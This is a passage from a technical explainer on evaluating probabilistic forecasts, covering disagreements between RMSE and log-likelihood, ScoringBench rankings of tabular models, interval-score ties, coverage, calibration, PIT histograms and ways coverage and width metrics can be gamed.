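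These differences are too large to be due to chance. The standard error of each log-likelihood was 0.002, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two RMSEs (0.997 to 1.005 and 1.022 to 1.029) do not overlap. More data wouldn't remove the disagreement, because each model has a fault that fitting can't correct. A Laplace model with a fitted intercept would match the normal model on RMSE and beat it on NLPD.

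Deshpande and colleagues built both pairs to disagree, so the examples show that reversals can happen, but not how often. The researchers note that both examples depend on models that are wrong in some respect, which they consider unavoidable in practice.

### A better log-likelihood with a worse posterior

Deshpande and colleagues also found that log-likelihood can favour the worse of two approximations to a Bayesian model. Such a model starts with a prior distribution for its parameters and updates it using the data to give the posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains a parameter with posterior probability 95%. Computing the posterior exactly is often impractical, so researchers approximate it, and many compare approximations by test log-likelihood.

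In the simplest example, the researchers generated 100 observations around a line with slope 1. The noise variance increased with x, but their model assumed that it was 1 everywhere. The exact posterior gave a 95% credible interval for the slope of [0.63, 1.07], so an analyst would conclude that x and y are related. The researchers then progressively widened an accurate approximation to this posterior, and the log-likelihood improved. The approximation with the best log-likelihood had an interval of [−0.29, 1.99], which includes zero, so an analyst using it would not conclude that x and y are related.

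The cause is the overconfidence discussed earlier. The true noise variance averaged about 1.8, while the model assumed 1. A Bayesian forecast also includes variance from uncertainty about the line, but under the exact posterior this added only about 0.02 on average, so the forecasts were too narrow. The widest approximation added about 0.68, which brought its total variance to 1.68, much closer to the truth, but only because it greatly exaggerated the uncertainty about the line.

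The same thing happened when the researchers did not deliberately widen anything. They fitted a straight line to 500 observations from a curve using SWAG, which approximates the posterior from the parameter values an optimiser visits near its solution. The width of the approximation depends on the learning rate, which controls the size of the optimiser's steps. Of the five rates they tried, the one with the best test log-likelihood gave the worst approximation. Its interval for the slope was [−4.46, 0.74], compared with [−1.96, −1.79] for the exact posterior.

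Even a correctly specified model can have this problem when data are scarce. With only ten observations from a linear model of the right form, some overly wide approximations had clearly better log-likelihoods than the exact posterior. NLPD measures how close a forecast is to the true distribution of outcomes. After ten observations, the exact posterior's forecast can differ from that distribution, and the forecast from a poor approximation to the posterior may happen to be closer.

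Deshpande and colleagues advise researchers to state the purpose of an analysis and choose a metric to match, rather than endorsing or rejecting log-likelihood in general. Squared error is suitable if the aim is an accurate mean, and they suggest the Dawid-Sebastiani score if the mean and variance both matter. If the aim is to approximate a posterior, they consider log-likelihood inappropriate for comparing methods. They suggest checking the approximation against exact results where these exist, or against a long run of an established sampling algorithm.

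### How much do rankings change across 101 datasets?

The models in ScoringBench predict a numeric column of a table from the other columns. Many are tabular foundation models, neural networks that are trained on a large collection of tables and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. TabPFN and TabICL are the best-known families. Other models in the benchmark use decision trees or train a neural network from scratch on each dataset.

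Landsgesell and colleagues evaluated each model with five-fold cross-validation on each dataset. They averaged the five results because the training sets overlap, so the results are not independent. They then combined the results across datasets in two ways. The first ranks the models on each dataset and averages the ranks. The second measures how many standard deviations each model's score is from the average score on that dataset, which preserves the size of the differences. The two methods order the models similarly, with correlations of 0.95 for RMSE and 0.98 for the 90% interval score.

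The following mean ranks are from the October 2026 version. A mean rank of 1 would mean a model was best on every dataset. The interval score adds the width of the 90% interval to a penalty for outcomes outside it.

| Model | RMSE | CRPS | 90% interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| exaonetabular | 8.6 | 8.7 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN v3 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| TabICLv2 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| TabPFN v2.6 | 18.1 | 22.9 | 22.8 |
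| TabPFN v2.5, fine-tuned on the interval score | 20.2 | 19.7 | 15.5 |
| TabICLv2 with a conformal wrapper | 23.2 | 32.0 | 33.7 |
| Forest diffusion flow | 35.5 | 41.4 | 45.8 |
| NGBoost (normal distribution) | 37.9 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The top three models are the same in all three columns, with exaonetabular first, TabPFN v3 second and a fine-tuned version of TabPFN v2.5 third. Further down, the typical model's mean rank differs by about 1.5 places between RMSE and the interval score, and only four of the 51 models move by more than five places.

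Some pairs do change order. TabPFN v2.6 is 2.2 places ahead of the model fine-tuned on the interval score when RMSE decides, and 7.2 places behind it on the interval score. To judge whether such gaps could be chance, Landsgesell and colleagues use the Nemenyi test, which treats two models as different if their mean ranks differ by more than

CD = q · √(M(M + 1)/(6D)),

where M is the number of models, D is the number of datasets and q is a constant that depends on M and the significance level. For 51 models and 101 datasets at the 5% level, q is about 4.0, so the critical difference is about 8.4 places. Neither gap between these two models reaches it.

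Forest diffusion flow and NGBoost give a stronger example. Their RMSE ranks are only 2.4 places apart, with forest diffusion flow ahead, but on the interval score NGBoost leads by 9.0 places, which is significant. No pair of models in the October tables has a significant gap in one direction on RMSE and a significant gap in the other on the interval score. The usual problem is therefore that RMSE fails to distinguish two models whose intervals differ in quality. (The test compares two models on one metric. It cannot be used to decide whether one model's shift between metrics is significant.)

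Ranks also don't show how small the differences between models can be. Landsgesell and colleagues report an effect size comparing each model with the top-ranked one. On RMSE, they class it as negligible for most models, including TabPFN v2.6 and the version fine-tuned on the interval score.

The fine-tuned versions of TabPFN v2.5 differ mainly in the score used for fine-tuning, so comparing them shows how the training objective contributes to such reversals. Without fine-tuning, TabPFN v2.5 has a mean rank of 19.3 on RMSE and 17.8 on the interval score. Fine-tuning on squared error improves these ranks to 14.1 and 15.9. Fine-tuning on the interval score improves the interval score rank slightly more, to 15.5, but slightly worsens the RMSE rank, to 20.2. All these changes are smaller than the critical difference, though they are in the expected direction.

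The largest shift in the table comes from adding a conformal wrapper to TabICLv2. The wrapper adjusts the model's intervals using its errors on data held back from training. People use such wrappers to bring coverage close to the stated level, but here the mean rank on interval score worsened from 12.6 to 33.7. A variant that adjusts the intervals separately for different groups of cases did slightly worse, at 35.8. The RMSE rank also worsened, from 15.9 to 23.2, perhaps because holding back data left less for the model to learn from. These ranks alone do not show whether the wrapped intervals were too wide, too narrow or badly matched to individual cases.

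An earlier version of ScoringBench, from March 2026, contains a much larger reversal. It compared 32 models on 97 datasets, using R² for point accuracy, which ranks models the same way as RMSE on any given test set. It also used the continuous ranked logarithmic score (CRLS), which is related to CRPS but penalises errors in the cumulative distribution logarithmically.

| Model | R² | CRLS |
|---|---|---|
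| TabPFN v2.6 | 13.4 | 25.5 |
| CatBoost, predicting quantiles | 26.4 | 7.4 |

The critical difference for that version is about 5.1 places, so both gaps are significant and point in opposite directions. However, all the models that predict a set of quantiles gained on CRLS, including TabICLv2 and a version of XGBoost, another tree-based method, so part of the shift may come from how the benchmark turns quantiles into a full distribution. In the October tables, CatBoost does worse on CRPS and the interval score than on RMSE, so its apparent strength depends on which distributional score one uses.

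None of these scores is NLPD. The October version does report a near-equivalent, the density power divergence with its parameter b set to 0.01. In its standard form, the score for a forecast density f and outcome y is

∫ f(x)^(1+b) dx − (1 + 1/b) · f(y)^b.

After adding the constant 1/b, which does not affect rankings, this approaches −log f(y) as b approaches zero. At b = 0.01 the two are close for ordinary outcomes. For day 4 of the temperature example, the log penalty of 5.42 nats becomes 5.31. Large penalties shrink more. The overconfident forecaster's penalty for missing by 3 falls from 18.2 to 16.8, and a forecast that gives the outcome zero density gets a penalty of about 101 instead of an infinite one.

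CRPS and the interval score penalize large misses even less heavily, because their penalties grow in proportion to the miss, while the log penalty of a normal forecast grows with its square. The agreement in the October tables may therefore overstate how well RMSE and NLPD agree. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (Izbicki and Rodrigues, 2026) reports mean test log-likelihood itself, but its six metrics cover only density accuracy, calibration, sharpness and compute use, so it cannot show how well RMSE and NLPD agree.

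The ScoringBench rankings depended little on the amount of data. When Landsgesell and colleagues repeated the comparison with the datasets capped at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 8,000 observations, the resulting rankings were highly correlated.

### What changes within 5% of the best squared error?

Models with nearly the same squared error can make very different predictions. *Expectations vs. Realities* (Green, Abdallah and Silva Filho, 2026) studied this for time series forecasts many steps ahead, comparing the spread of a model's predictions over all test cases with the spread of the outcomes. A model that predicts nearly the average every time may have a good squared error, but its predictions vary far less than the outcomes do.

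They measure this mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, W₁. For equal numbers of predictions and outcomes, one sorts both lists and averages the absolute differences between values in matching positions, so the result does not depend on which prediction belonged to which outcome. Green and colleagues call a small distance "marginal realism".

They prove that no single-number forecast can have both the lowest mean squared error and the same distribution as the outcomes, unless the outcomes are perfectly predictable. The proof rests on the law of total variance. If X is the information available to the forecaster, then

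Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The prediction with the lowest mean squared error is E[Y | X], and its variance is the first term on the right. The second term is positive whenever X leaves some uncertainty about Y, so these predictions vary less than the outcomes.

A small increase in squared error can remove much of the mismatch between the distributions of predictions and outcomes. Suppose the predictable and unpredictable parts of an outcome are independent and normal, each with variance 1. The best predictions then have a standard deviation of 1, while the outcomes have one of 1.414. If a forecaster multiplies each prediction's distance from the overall mean by c, the mean squared error becomes 1 + (c − 1)². Matching the distributions fully requires c = 1.414, which raises the error by 17%. But c = 1.22 raises it by only 5% and removes 54% of the Wasserstein distance between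 them. This is because the error changes little near its minimum at c = 1, while the distance falls linearly as c rises to 1.414.

Green and colleagues looked for such opportunities in nine real datasets covering electricity, traffic, weather, air quality and exchange rates. They took seven series from each dataset and forecast each of the next 200 steps, which gave 12,600 comparisons. For each comparison, they found the model with the lowest mean squared error and searched for a more realistic model whose error was within 5% of that minimum. The median improvement in W₁ was 17.3%. The median success rate was 30.6%, where success means the percentage gain in realism exceeded the percentage loss in accuracy.

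For the weather data, Green and colleagues report a median improvement of 22.6% but a success rate of 38.4%. The median presumably covers only comparisons in which a suitable alternative existed, because if half of all comparisons had gained at least 22.6% while losing no more than 5% in accuracy, at least half would have been successes. Relaxing the accuracy requirement therefore brought no worthwhile gain in most of the 12,600 comparisons.

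The models in that test were fairly simple: linear regression, decision trees, small neural networks and a flexible density model called a normalizing flow. When Green and colleagues added stronger models and repeated the analysis on five datasets, the median improvement ranged from 8.8% to 17.1%, and the improvement exceeded 5% in 67% to 94% of cases. With more good models to choose from, near-ties in squared error were common, and the nearly tied models often differed in spread.

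The type of forecast mattered more than the dataset. Models that predicted all steps at once, as single numbers, had the lowest squared error in 60% of comparisons but the lowest W₁ in 6%. Normalizing flows that predicted all steps at once and reported one random draw never had the lowest squared error, but they had the lowest W₁ in 49% of comparisons. This is expected in theory, because a random draw from the true distribution has twice the mean squared error of the true mean. The draw and the outcome each contribute the same variance.

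This trade-off is different from the disagreement between RMSE and NLPD. Green and colleagues did not compare models on NLPD, and a forecaster who reports a whole distribution does not have to choose between an accurate mean and a realistic spread. A forecaster with no skill could also get a low W₁ by drawing each prediction at random from past outcomes, since the predictions could match the distribution of outcomes while ignoring everything known about each case.

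For probabilistic forecasts, Green and colleagues also checked whether the more realistic alternative within the 5% band simply had wider intervals. On exchange rates it often did, and the median increase in width was 26%. On traffic, weather, electricity-transformer and simulated data, the median width barely changed, but W₁ still improved by 10% to 14%. Coverage of the 80% intervals was typically no worse. Green and colleagues recommend keeping squared error as the main criterion, choosing among near-ties by W₁, and rejecting any candidate with clearly worse coverage or needlessly wide intervals.

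## How can two interval methods earn the same score with different widths and coverage?

An interval score penalizes both width and outcomes that fall outside the interval. Two methods can therefore earn the same score even if one is penalized mainly for width and the other mainly for misses. Forecasters with different spreads can also have the same NLPD, because it rises both when the stated spread is too large and when it is too small. The wide and narrow example forecasters have the same RMSE and NLPD, but the wide forecaster's 95% intervals are nearly twice as wide and contain 99.4% of outcomes, compared with 86.1% for the narrow forecaster's.

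### The wide and narrow forecasters

The spread penalty ½(r − 1 − log r) rises without limit on both sides of r = 1, so exactly two variance ratios give each positive penalty, one below 1 (intervals too wide) and one above 1 (intervals too narrow).

Two values of r give the same penalty when they have the same r − log r, or equivalently the same r·e^(−r). The wide forecaster has r = 0.5, so its r·e^(−r) is 0.303. The only other ratio with that value is about 1.756, which a forecaster with an RMSE of 1 has if its stated standard deviation is 0.755.

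The table breaks down each forecaster's long-run NLPD. The NLPD is the sum of the first two columns and the constant 0.919, apart from rounding.

| Forecaster | Log of stated standard deviation | Squared-error term | NLPD | Width of 95% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0.500 | 1.419 | 3.92 | 95.0% |
| Wide | 0.347 | 0.250 | 1.516 | 5.54 | 99.4% |
| Narrow | −0.282 | 0.878 | 1.516 | 2.96 | 86.1% |

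The wide forecaster's 95% intervals extend 2.77 on either side of the mean, and the narrow forecaster's extend 1.48. The actual errors have a standard deviation of 1, so each forecaster's coverage is the probability that a standard normal variable falls within that distance of zero.

RMSE can't separate the two forecasters because they predict the same means. NLPD does separate them on any single outcome, but the differences cancel on average. If the error is e, the narrow forecaster's log penalty minus the wide forecaster's is

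0.628 · (e² − 1).

The narrow forecaster therefore has the lower penalty whenever the error is smaller than 1, which happens in 68% of cases, but by at most 0.628 nats. In the other 32%, its penalty is higher, by 5.0 nats when the error is 3. Because e² averages 1, the two forecasters have the same average penalty in the long run.

In a finite sample, the NLPD gap is 0.628 times the amount by which the mean squared error differs from 1, so which forecaster scores better depends on chance. With 100 forecasts, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.09 nats, almost as large as both forecasters' spread penalty of 0.097. The number of misses distinguishes the forecasters much more clearly. In 100 forecasts, the expected number of outcomes outside the intervals is about 14 for the narrow ones and less than one for the wide ones.

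### The interval score

Calculating NLPD requires a full density, but many forecasters publish only intervals. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, discuss the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States as a median and a set of intervals. They recommend scores built from the interval score. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, it is

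(u − l) + (2/α) · (distance from the outcome to the interval),

where the distance is zero if the outcome is inside. Gneiting and Raftery trace the score to work by Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, and many papers call it the Winkler score.

For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so the penalty for a miss is 40 times the distance between the outcome and the interval. On day 1 of the temperature example, the interval ran from 16.1 to 23.9 °C and contained the outcome, so the score is the width, 7.84. On day 4 the interval was half as wide, at 3.92, but the outcome was 1.04 °C above its upper end, which adds a penalty of 41.6 and brings the score to 45.5.

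The factor 2/α makes the score proper. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end of the interval slightly. The width grows by that amount every time, while the penalty shrinks by 2/α times that amount whenever the outcome is above u. The expected score therefore changes at the rate

1 − (2/α) · P(Y > u).

This is zero when the probability of an outcome above u is α/2, or 2.5% for a 95% interval. Raising u improves the score if u is below that point and worsens it if u is above. The same reasoning applies to the lower end. So the expected score, like the spread penalty, is lowest at the correct interval and rises as either end moves away from its correct value.

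For an interval of ±c around a standard normal outcome, the expected score is

2c + (4/α) · [φ(c) − c(1 − Φ(c))],

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(c) the probability of an outcome below c. The first term is the width and the second the average penalty for misses. Four 95% intervals compare as follows.

| Interval | Width | Miss penalty | Interval score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
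| ±1.96 (ideal) | 3.92 | 0.76 | 4.68 | 95.0% |
| ±2.77 (wide) | 5.54 | 0.07 | 5.61 | 99.4% |
| ±1.48 (narrow) | 2.96 | 2.46 | 5.42 | 86.1% |
| ±1.43 | 2.86 | 2.75 | 5.61 | 84.7% |

The intervals ±2.77 and ±1.43 both score 5.61. Width makes up almost all of the wider interval's score but about half of the narrower one's, and the rest comes from misses.

At the 95% level, the interval score is slightly better for the narrow forecaster than for the wide one, as is CRPS. The order depends on the level, however. With 99% intervals, the wide forecaster scores 7.30 and the narrow one 7.83, because each unit by which an outcome falls outside the interval is penalized by 200 instead of 40. The 95% scores therefore don't show that the narrow forecaster is better in general.

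The interval score can favor narrow intervals even when their coverage is inadequate. The narrow forecaster's 95% intervals miss almost three times as often as they should, yet they score better than intervals that hardly ever miss. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* (2025) therefore goes too far in describing the score as rewarding narrow intervals only if they also have adequate coverage.

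### Ties between fitted methods

Near-ties of this kind also occur with real data. Popa, Basu and Wells (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing*, forecast daily ozone levels in Los Angeles and put 95% intervals from six methods around the same point forecasts, so RMSE was 0.360 in standardised units for all six. Five of the methods are conformal, meaning they set interval widths from earlier forecast errors. The table below compares two of these. Split conformal prediction calculates one margin from a fixed block of past data and uses it for every forecast. Reservoir conformal prediction gives more weight to errors made when recent conditions were similar. The penalty for misses is the score minus the width.

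| Method | Coverage | Width | Miss penalty | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96.3% | 1.573 | 0.222 | 1.795 |
| Reservoir conformal | 92.9% | 1.369 | 0.428 | 1.797 |

The two methods' scores differ by about 0.1%. The reservoir intervals are 13% narrower than those from split conformal prediction, but they missed on about 230 of the roughly 3,200 test days, nearly twice as many as the other method's 120 or so. The average miss was about 0.15 for both methods, calculated by dividing each penalty by 40 times the miss rate. Popa and colleagues warn against reading the reservoir method's narrower ozone intervals as a gain in efficiency, since their coverage is below 95%.

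*When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (Cai, Haugh and Li, 2026) compares 90% intervals for a portfolio's next-day gain in a simulated options market. One method scored 1.92 with an average width of 37.4 and coverage of 92.6%, while another scored 1.89 with an average width of 28.5 and coverage of 89.9%. These scores appear to be the ones defined above divided by 20. If so, width accounts for about 97% of the first score and 75% of the second.

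Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2025), in *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, had to choose between two methods with similar scores. Both methods put intervals around the International Monetary Fund's point forecasts using its past errors. One ignores the direction of those errors and gives symmetric intervals, while the other keeps the direction. For inflation forecasts made in the autumn of the same year, both scored 0.12 on a weighted sum of interval scores for 50% and 80% intervals. But the symmetric 80% intervals contained 76% of outcomes and the directional ones only 64%. Becker and colleagues chose the symmetric method, partly because its coverage was generally closer to the stated level. (They report the scores to two decimals, so the tie may not be exact.)

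Gneiting and Raftery show how the interval score changes as one method's intervals widen. For each of 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, they centred a normal distribution on the average of five weather model runs. They set its standard deviation by multiplying that of the runs by a factor, and tried a range of factors. The 90% intervals scored best at a factor of 1.72 and worse on either side, so two sets of intervals, one narrower and one wider than the best, could earn the same score. Coverage reached 90% only at a factor of 2.11, so the best-scoring intervals missed more than 10% of outcomes.

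### Why ties must exist

The same argument applies to other distributions and scores. Suppose a forecaster's expected score changes continuously as its stated spread increases, and is lowest only at the correct spread. The expected score then falls to its minimum and rises again, so it takes any value slightly above the minimum at least twice, once with too little spread and once with too much. Switching to another strictly proper score changes which forecasts tie but doesn't eliminate ties.

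An interval with the ideal width of 3.92, but centred 0.607 too high, also has an expected score of 5.61, with coverage of 90.7%. So a score of 5.61 could mean that the intervals are too wide, too narrow or in the wrong place. If the centre of the interval is also the predictive mean, an error in its position will show up in RMSE, but RMSE can't distinguish intervals that are too wide from those that are too narrow.

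Rare large misses and frequent small ones can produce the same average miss penalty. For a 95% interval, missing by 1 unit in 1% of cases adds 0.4 to the average score, and so does missing by 0.1 units in 10% of cases. Two methods with the same width and penalty can therefore have coverage of 99% and 90%. The penalty also doesn't show whether outcomes fell above or below the interval, so Bracher and colleagues plot separate penalties for each side.

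Strict propriety doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the true distribution has the best expected score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* points out that there is no general guarantee for forecasts whose scores are only close to the minimum, and that in practice nobody knows whether a forecast has reached the minimum. In the ozone example, the true conditional distribution is unknown, so we can't tell from a score of 1.795 how much the forecast could improve.

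Some scores guarantee an order among imperfect forecasts, but only in limited cases. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) studies scores under which a forecast that lies between the truth and another forecast must have an expected score between theirs. NLPD behaves this way for the stated standard deviation in the example. Stating 1.2 instead of the correct 1 gives an NLPD of 1.448, between the ideal forecaster's 1.419 and the wide forecaster's 1.516. However, the wide and narrow forecasters are on opposite sides of the truth, so this property doesn't determine their order. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) concludes that when none of the competing forecasts is perfect, one cannot settle their relative merit definitively without an additional measure of quality.

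Intervals are easiest to compare when their coverage is correct. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, give a justification for the usual advice to prefer the shortest interval in that case. When coverage is wrong, they find a trade-off between calibration and length. They call the general problem of comparing intervals "difficult, and perhaps unsolvable" when forecasters specify only a confidence level and not which quantiles the endpoints represent.

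The interval score avoids part of that difficulty by assuming that the ends are specific quantiles, such as the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles for a 95% interval. For that interval, each unit of distance by which an observation falls outside counts as much as 40 units of width. Gneiting and Raftery argue that a meaningful comparison of intervals requires either equal coverage or equal width, and they apply the score to intervals with the same nominal coverage. But methods with the same nominal coverage can have very different actual coverage, as the tied intervals do.

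### Who should prefer which method?

A user whose loss equals the interval's width plus 40 times the distance of each miss has no reason to prefer ±2.77 to ±1.43, or the reverse, but most users' losses are different.

A hospital might forecast how many beds it will need each day and keep enough ready to reach the upper end of the interval. Suppose the actual number varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of 10 beds. With the wide method, the hospital keeps 28 beds more than the forecast and runs short on about one day a year. With the ±1.43 method, it keeps 14 more than the forecast and runs short on about 28 days a year. If turning patients away is much worse than leaving another 14 beds empty, the hospital should choose the wide method. Bracher and colleagues also discuss hospital beds, and suggest that the choice of score should depend on how serious different errors are for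 the people who use the forecast.

Researchers in several fields consider misses a more serious fault than excess width. *Design-Life Levels for Environmental Extremes* uses the interval score as its main criterion for intervals, but adds that in environmental risk a sharp method with too little coverage is not better in practice. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) says that moderate over-coverage is acceptable in many applications while under-coverage is critical, and it adds a penalty for under-coverage to the interval score. The added penalty makes the score more suitable for users who are more concerned about misses, but the total still doesn't show how much of it came from width.

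Other users lose more from unnecessarily wide intervals. When a pipeline carries different oil products one after another, neighbouring products mix, and operators need to predict the length of the mixed section. *Confidence interval estimation of mixed oil length with conditional diffusion model* (2024) reports that one method's 90% intervals contained 95.1% of outcomes, and argues that they were wide enough to waste resources.

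Suppose a household is waiting for a repair engineer whose arrival times vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of one hour. Someone must stay at home for 5.5 hours under the wide method and 2.9 hours under the ±1.43 method. The engineer arrives outside the longer window on fewer than 1% of visits and outside the shorter one on 15%. The longer window adds 2.69 hours of waiting and prevents a miss on 14.8% of visits. If the household minds every miss equally, however early or late the engineer is, the longer window is worthwhile only when a miss is at least as bad as about 18 extra hours at home. If the engineer can phone and agree a new time, the household should choose the shorter window.

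## What do calibration, coverage and width each show, and how does each mislead alone?

Coverage and calibration show whether a forecaster's stated probabilities match what happens, and width shows how much the forecasts narrow down the outcome. These measures can distinguish forecasters that tie on a score, but each can mislead on its own. A forecaster can get perfect coverage without knowing anything about the outcomes, or very narrow intervals by overstating its certainty.

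### Coverage at several levels

Measuring interval coverage at several stated probabilities tests more of the distribution than measuring it at one. These are the long-run results for the five example forecasters.

| Forecaster | 50% intervals | 80% intervals | 95% intervals | Average gap (points) | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 50.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 0 | 3.92 |
| Less accurate | 50.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% | 0 | 4.70 |
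| Wide | 66.0% | 93.0% | 99.4% | 11.1 | 5.54 |
| Narrow | 38.9% | 66.6% | 86.1% | 11.1 | 2.96 |
| Overconfident | 26.4% | 47.8% | 67.3% | 27.8 | 1.96 |

The wide forecaster's coverage is 16 points too high at the 50% level but only 4.4 points too high at the 95% level, because coverage can't exceed 100%. Someone who checked only the 95% intervals might think its forecasts were nearly right.

The average gap is a simple form of calibration error, which summarises the mismatch across levels in one number. Definitions differ. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, choose a set of probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and find the share p̂ⱼ of outcomes at or below the value that the forecast gave as its pⱼ quantile. The calibration error is then

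Σ wⱼ (pⱼ − p̂ⱼ)²,

where the wⱼ are weights. Pernot (2022), in *The long road to calibrated prediction uncertainty in computational chemistry*, takes the square root of such a sum, and also plots p̂ against p and measures the area between that curve and the diagonal. Calibration errors are therefore comparable only if people computed them in the same way.

Calibration error gives the size of the mismatch but not its direction. The wide and narrow forecasters both have an average gap of 11.1 points, although the first needs narrower intervals and the second needs wider ones. Calibration error also does not measure accuracy, so the ideal and less accurate forecasters both score zero.

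Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues found a similar tie when they trained two kinds of neural network on simulated data whose noise varied with the input. Both networks matched the true distribution's calibration error of 0.0001, but their NLPDs were 0.04 and 0.05 nats worse. It is therefore sensible to report calibration error with other measures, as Lorenzon and Regazzoni (2026) do in *Optimal Transport Dropout for Structured Predictive Uncertainty*. In one of their tests, a new method had a mean absolute calibration error of 0.077, compared with 0.183 for an established one, and was also better on two measures of point error and a proper score.

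### The probability integral transform

A forecaster can check every level at once with the probability integral transform (PIT). For a forecast with cumulative distribution function F and an outcome y, the PIT is F(y), the probability the forecast gave to values no higher than y. On day 1 of the temperature example, the outcome was half a standard deviation above the forecast mean, so its PIT value was 0.69. On day 4, it was three standard deviations above, so its PIT value was 0.999.

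If Y really follows a continuous, increasing distribution F, then for any u between 0 and 1

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = u.

A calibrated forecaster's PIT values are therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their histogram is flat. With ten bars, each contains about 10% of the outcomes. The next table shows what happens when the stated spread or mean is wrong.

| Forecaster | Lowest bar | Average of two middle bars | Highest bar | Shape |
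|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | Flat |
| Narrow | 16.7% | 7.6% | 16.7% | U |
| Wide | 3.5% | 14.0% | 3.5% | Hump |
| Ideal, but with every mean 0.5 too high | 21.7% | 8.8% | 3.7% | Slope |

When the distributions are too narrow, too many outcomes land in their tails, which makes the outer bars too tall. When they are too wide, too many outcomes land near the middle. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend 10 or 20 bars and note that coverage can be read from the histogram. With 20 bars, the middle 18 add up to the coverage of the central 90% intervals.

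A histogram's shape can suggest a fault but doesn't prove it. Suppose a forecaster states the noise correctly but predicts a mean that is 1 too high on half the occasions and 1 too low on the other half. Each outer bar then contains 20% of the outcomes, and the histogram is U-shaped. Widening the distributions would flatten the histogram without correcting the means, which are the real fault.

PIT values need an adjustment for counts and other whole-number outcomes, because even a perfect forecaster's values are not evenly spread. For a fair coin scored 0 or 1, they can only be 0.5 or 1. A common adjustment is to draw a random value between F(k − 1) and F(k), where k is the observed count. NFIDD's *Forecast evaluation*, from a course on forecasting infectious diseases, describes this method, but its formula starts from F(k) instead of F(k − 1) and can produce values above 1.

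### Perfect coverage without any information

A forecaster could randomly give the entire number line as its 95% interval with probability 0.95, and an empty interval otherwise. Its expected coverage would be exactly 95%, whatever the outcomes. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) calls such an interval "meaningless" because it reveals nothing about the data. Checking coverage separately for different kinds of cases doesn't reveal the problem either, because the random choice doesn't depend on the case and so expected coverage is 95% in every group.

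The forecaster can get the right coverage without choosing at random, by repeating a fixed cycle of infinite and empty intervals. Liu, Dobriban and Orabona (2026) describe this cycle in *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* and conclude that coverage alone is "a meaningless metric". At the 95% level, 19 infinite intervals and one empty one give exactly the right coverage in every 20 forecasts.

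A similar problem appeared in Liu and colleagues' test on the share price of American Express. One established method, which adjusts its intervals as errors arrive, covered 95.6% of days against a target of 95%. But at least a tenth of its intervals were infinitely wide, so their mean width was infinite. The median width was 12.6, compared with 11.5 for the method that Liu and colleagues propose, so the median alone would have hidden the infinite intervals.

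Reporting mean width alongside coverage exposes infinite intervals, but a forecaster can still game the pair. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction*, imagine two doctors predicting recovery times when 60% of patients recover within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Bob tells three quarters of patients, chosen at random, "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 years". Both are right for 60% of patients (for Bob, 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6), but Bob's intervals average 3.75 years, shorter than Alice's 4.

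To see when this works, let L(c) be the width needed for coverage c. Bob gives a useful interval with probability p and a zero-width one otherwise, so the useful intervals need coverage c/p. The average width is p · L(c/p), which is below L(c) exactly when

L(c/p) / (c/p) < L(c) / c.

Bob's trick therefore narrows the average interval when the wider interval has a lower ratio of width to coverage. For the doctors, the ratio falls from 4/0.6 = 6.67 to 5/0.8 = 6.25. For a single normal distribution, the ratio rises with coverage, for example from 4.13 at the 95% level to 5.20 at 99%, so the trick would widen the average interval. But Min and colleagues show that the trick can narrow it when noise has two separate peaks, because an interval that already spans both peaks needs little extra width to contain more outcomes. In their simulation with 80% intervals, the trick cut the average width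 from 21.9 to 21.3 without reducing coverage.

They suggest running a method several times on the same case and measuring how much the interval changes. Bob would fail this check because he might give the same patient a different answer each time. The interval score would also penalise his zero-width intervals according to how far each outcome fell from them.

### Narrow intervals and false certainty

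Width is easy to reduce because it doesn't depend on the outcomes. Among the five example forecasters, the overconfident one has the narrowest 95% intervals, at 1.96, and the ideal forecaster's are twice as wide. A forecaster who always stated a standard deviation of zero would have intervals of zero width. Pernot notes that no threshold separates sharp methods from unsharp ones, so width is useful for comparing methods but not for judging one in isolation.

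Different measures of sharpness can also give different numbers for the same forecasts. If half of a forecaster's distributions have a standard deviation of 0.5 and half have 2, the mean standard deviation is 1.25, but the square root of the mean variance, which Pernot uses, is 1.458. Neither figure shows that half the forecasts are much narrower than the rest. For this reason, Gneiting and colleagues recommend box plots of the interval widths, which show how much the widths vary.

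### Sharpness subject to calibration

The central principle of Gneiting and colleagues is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration, which means making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

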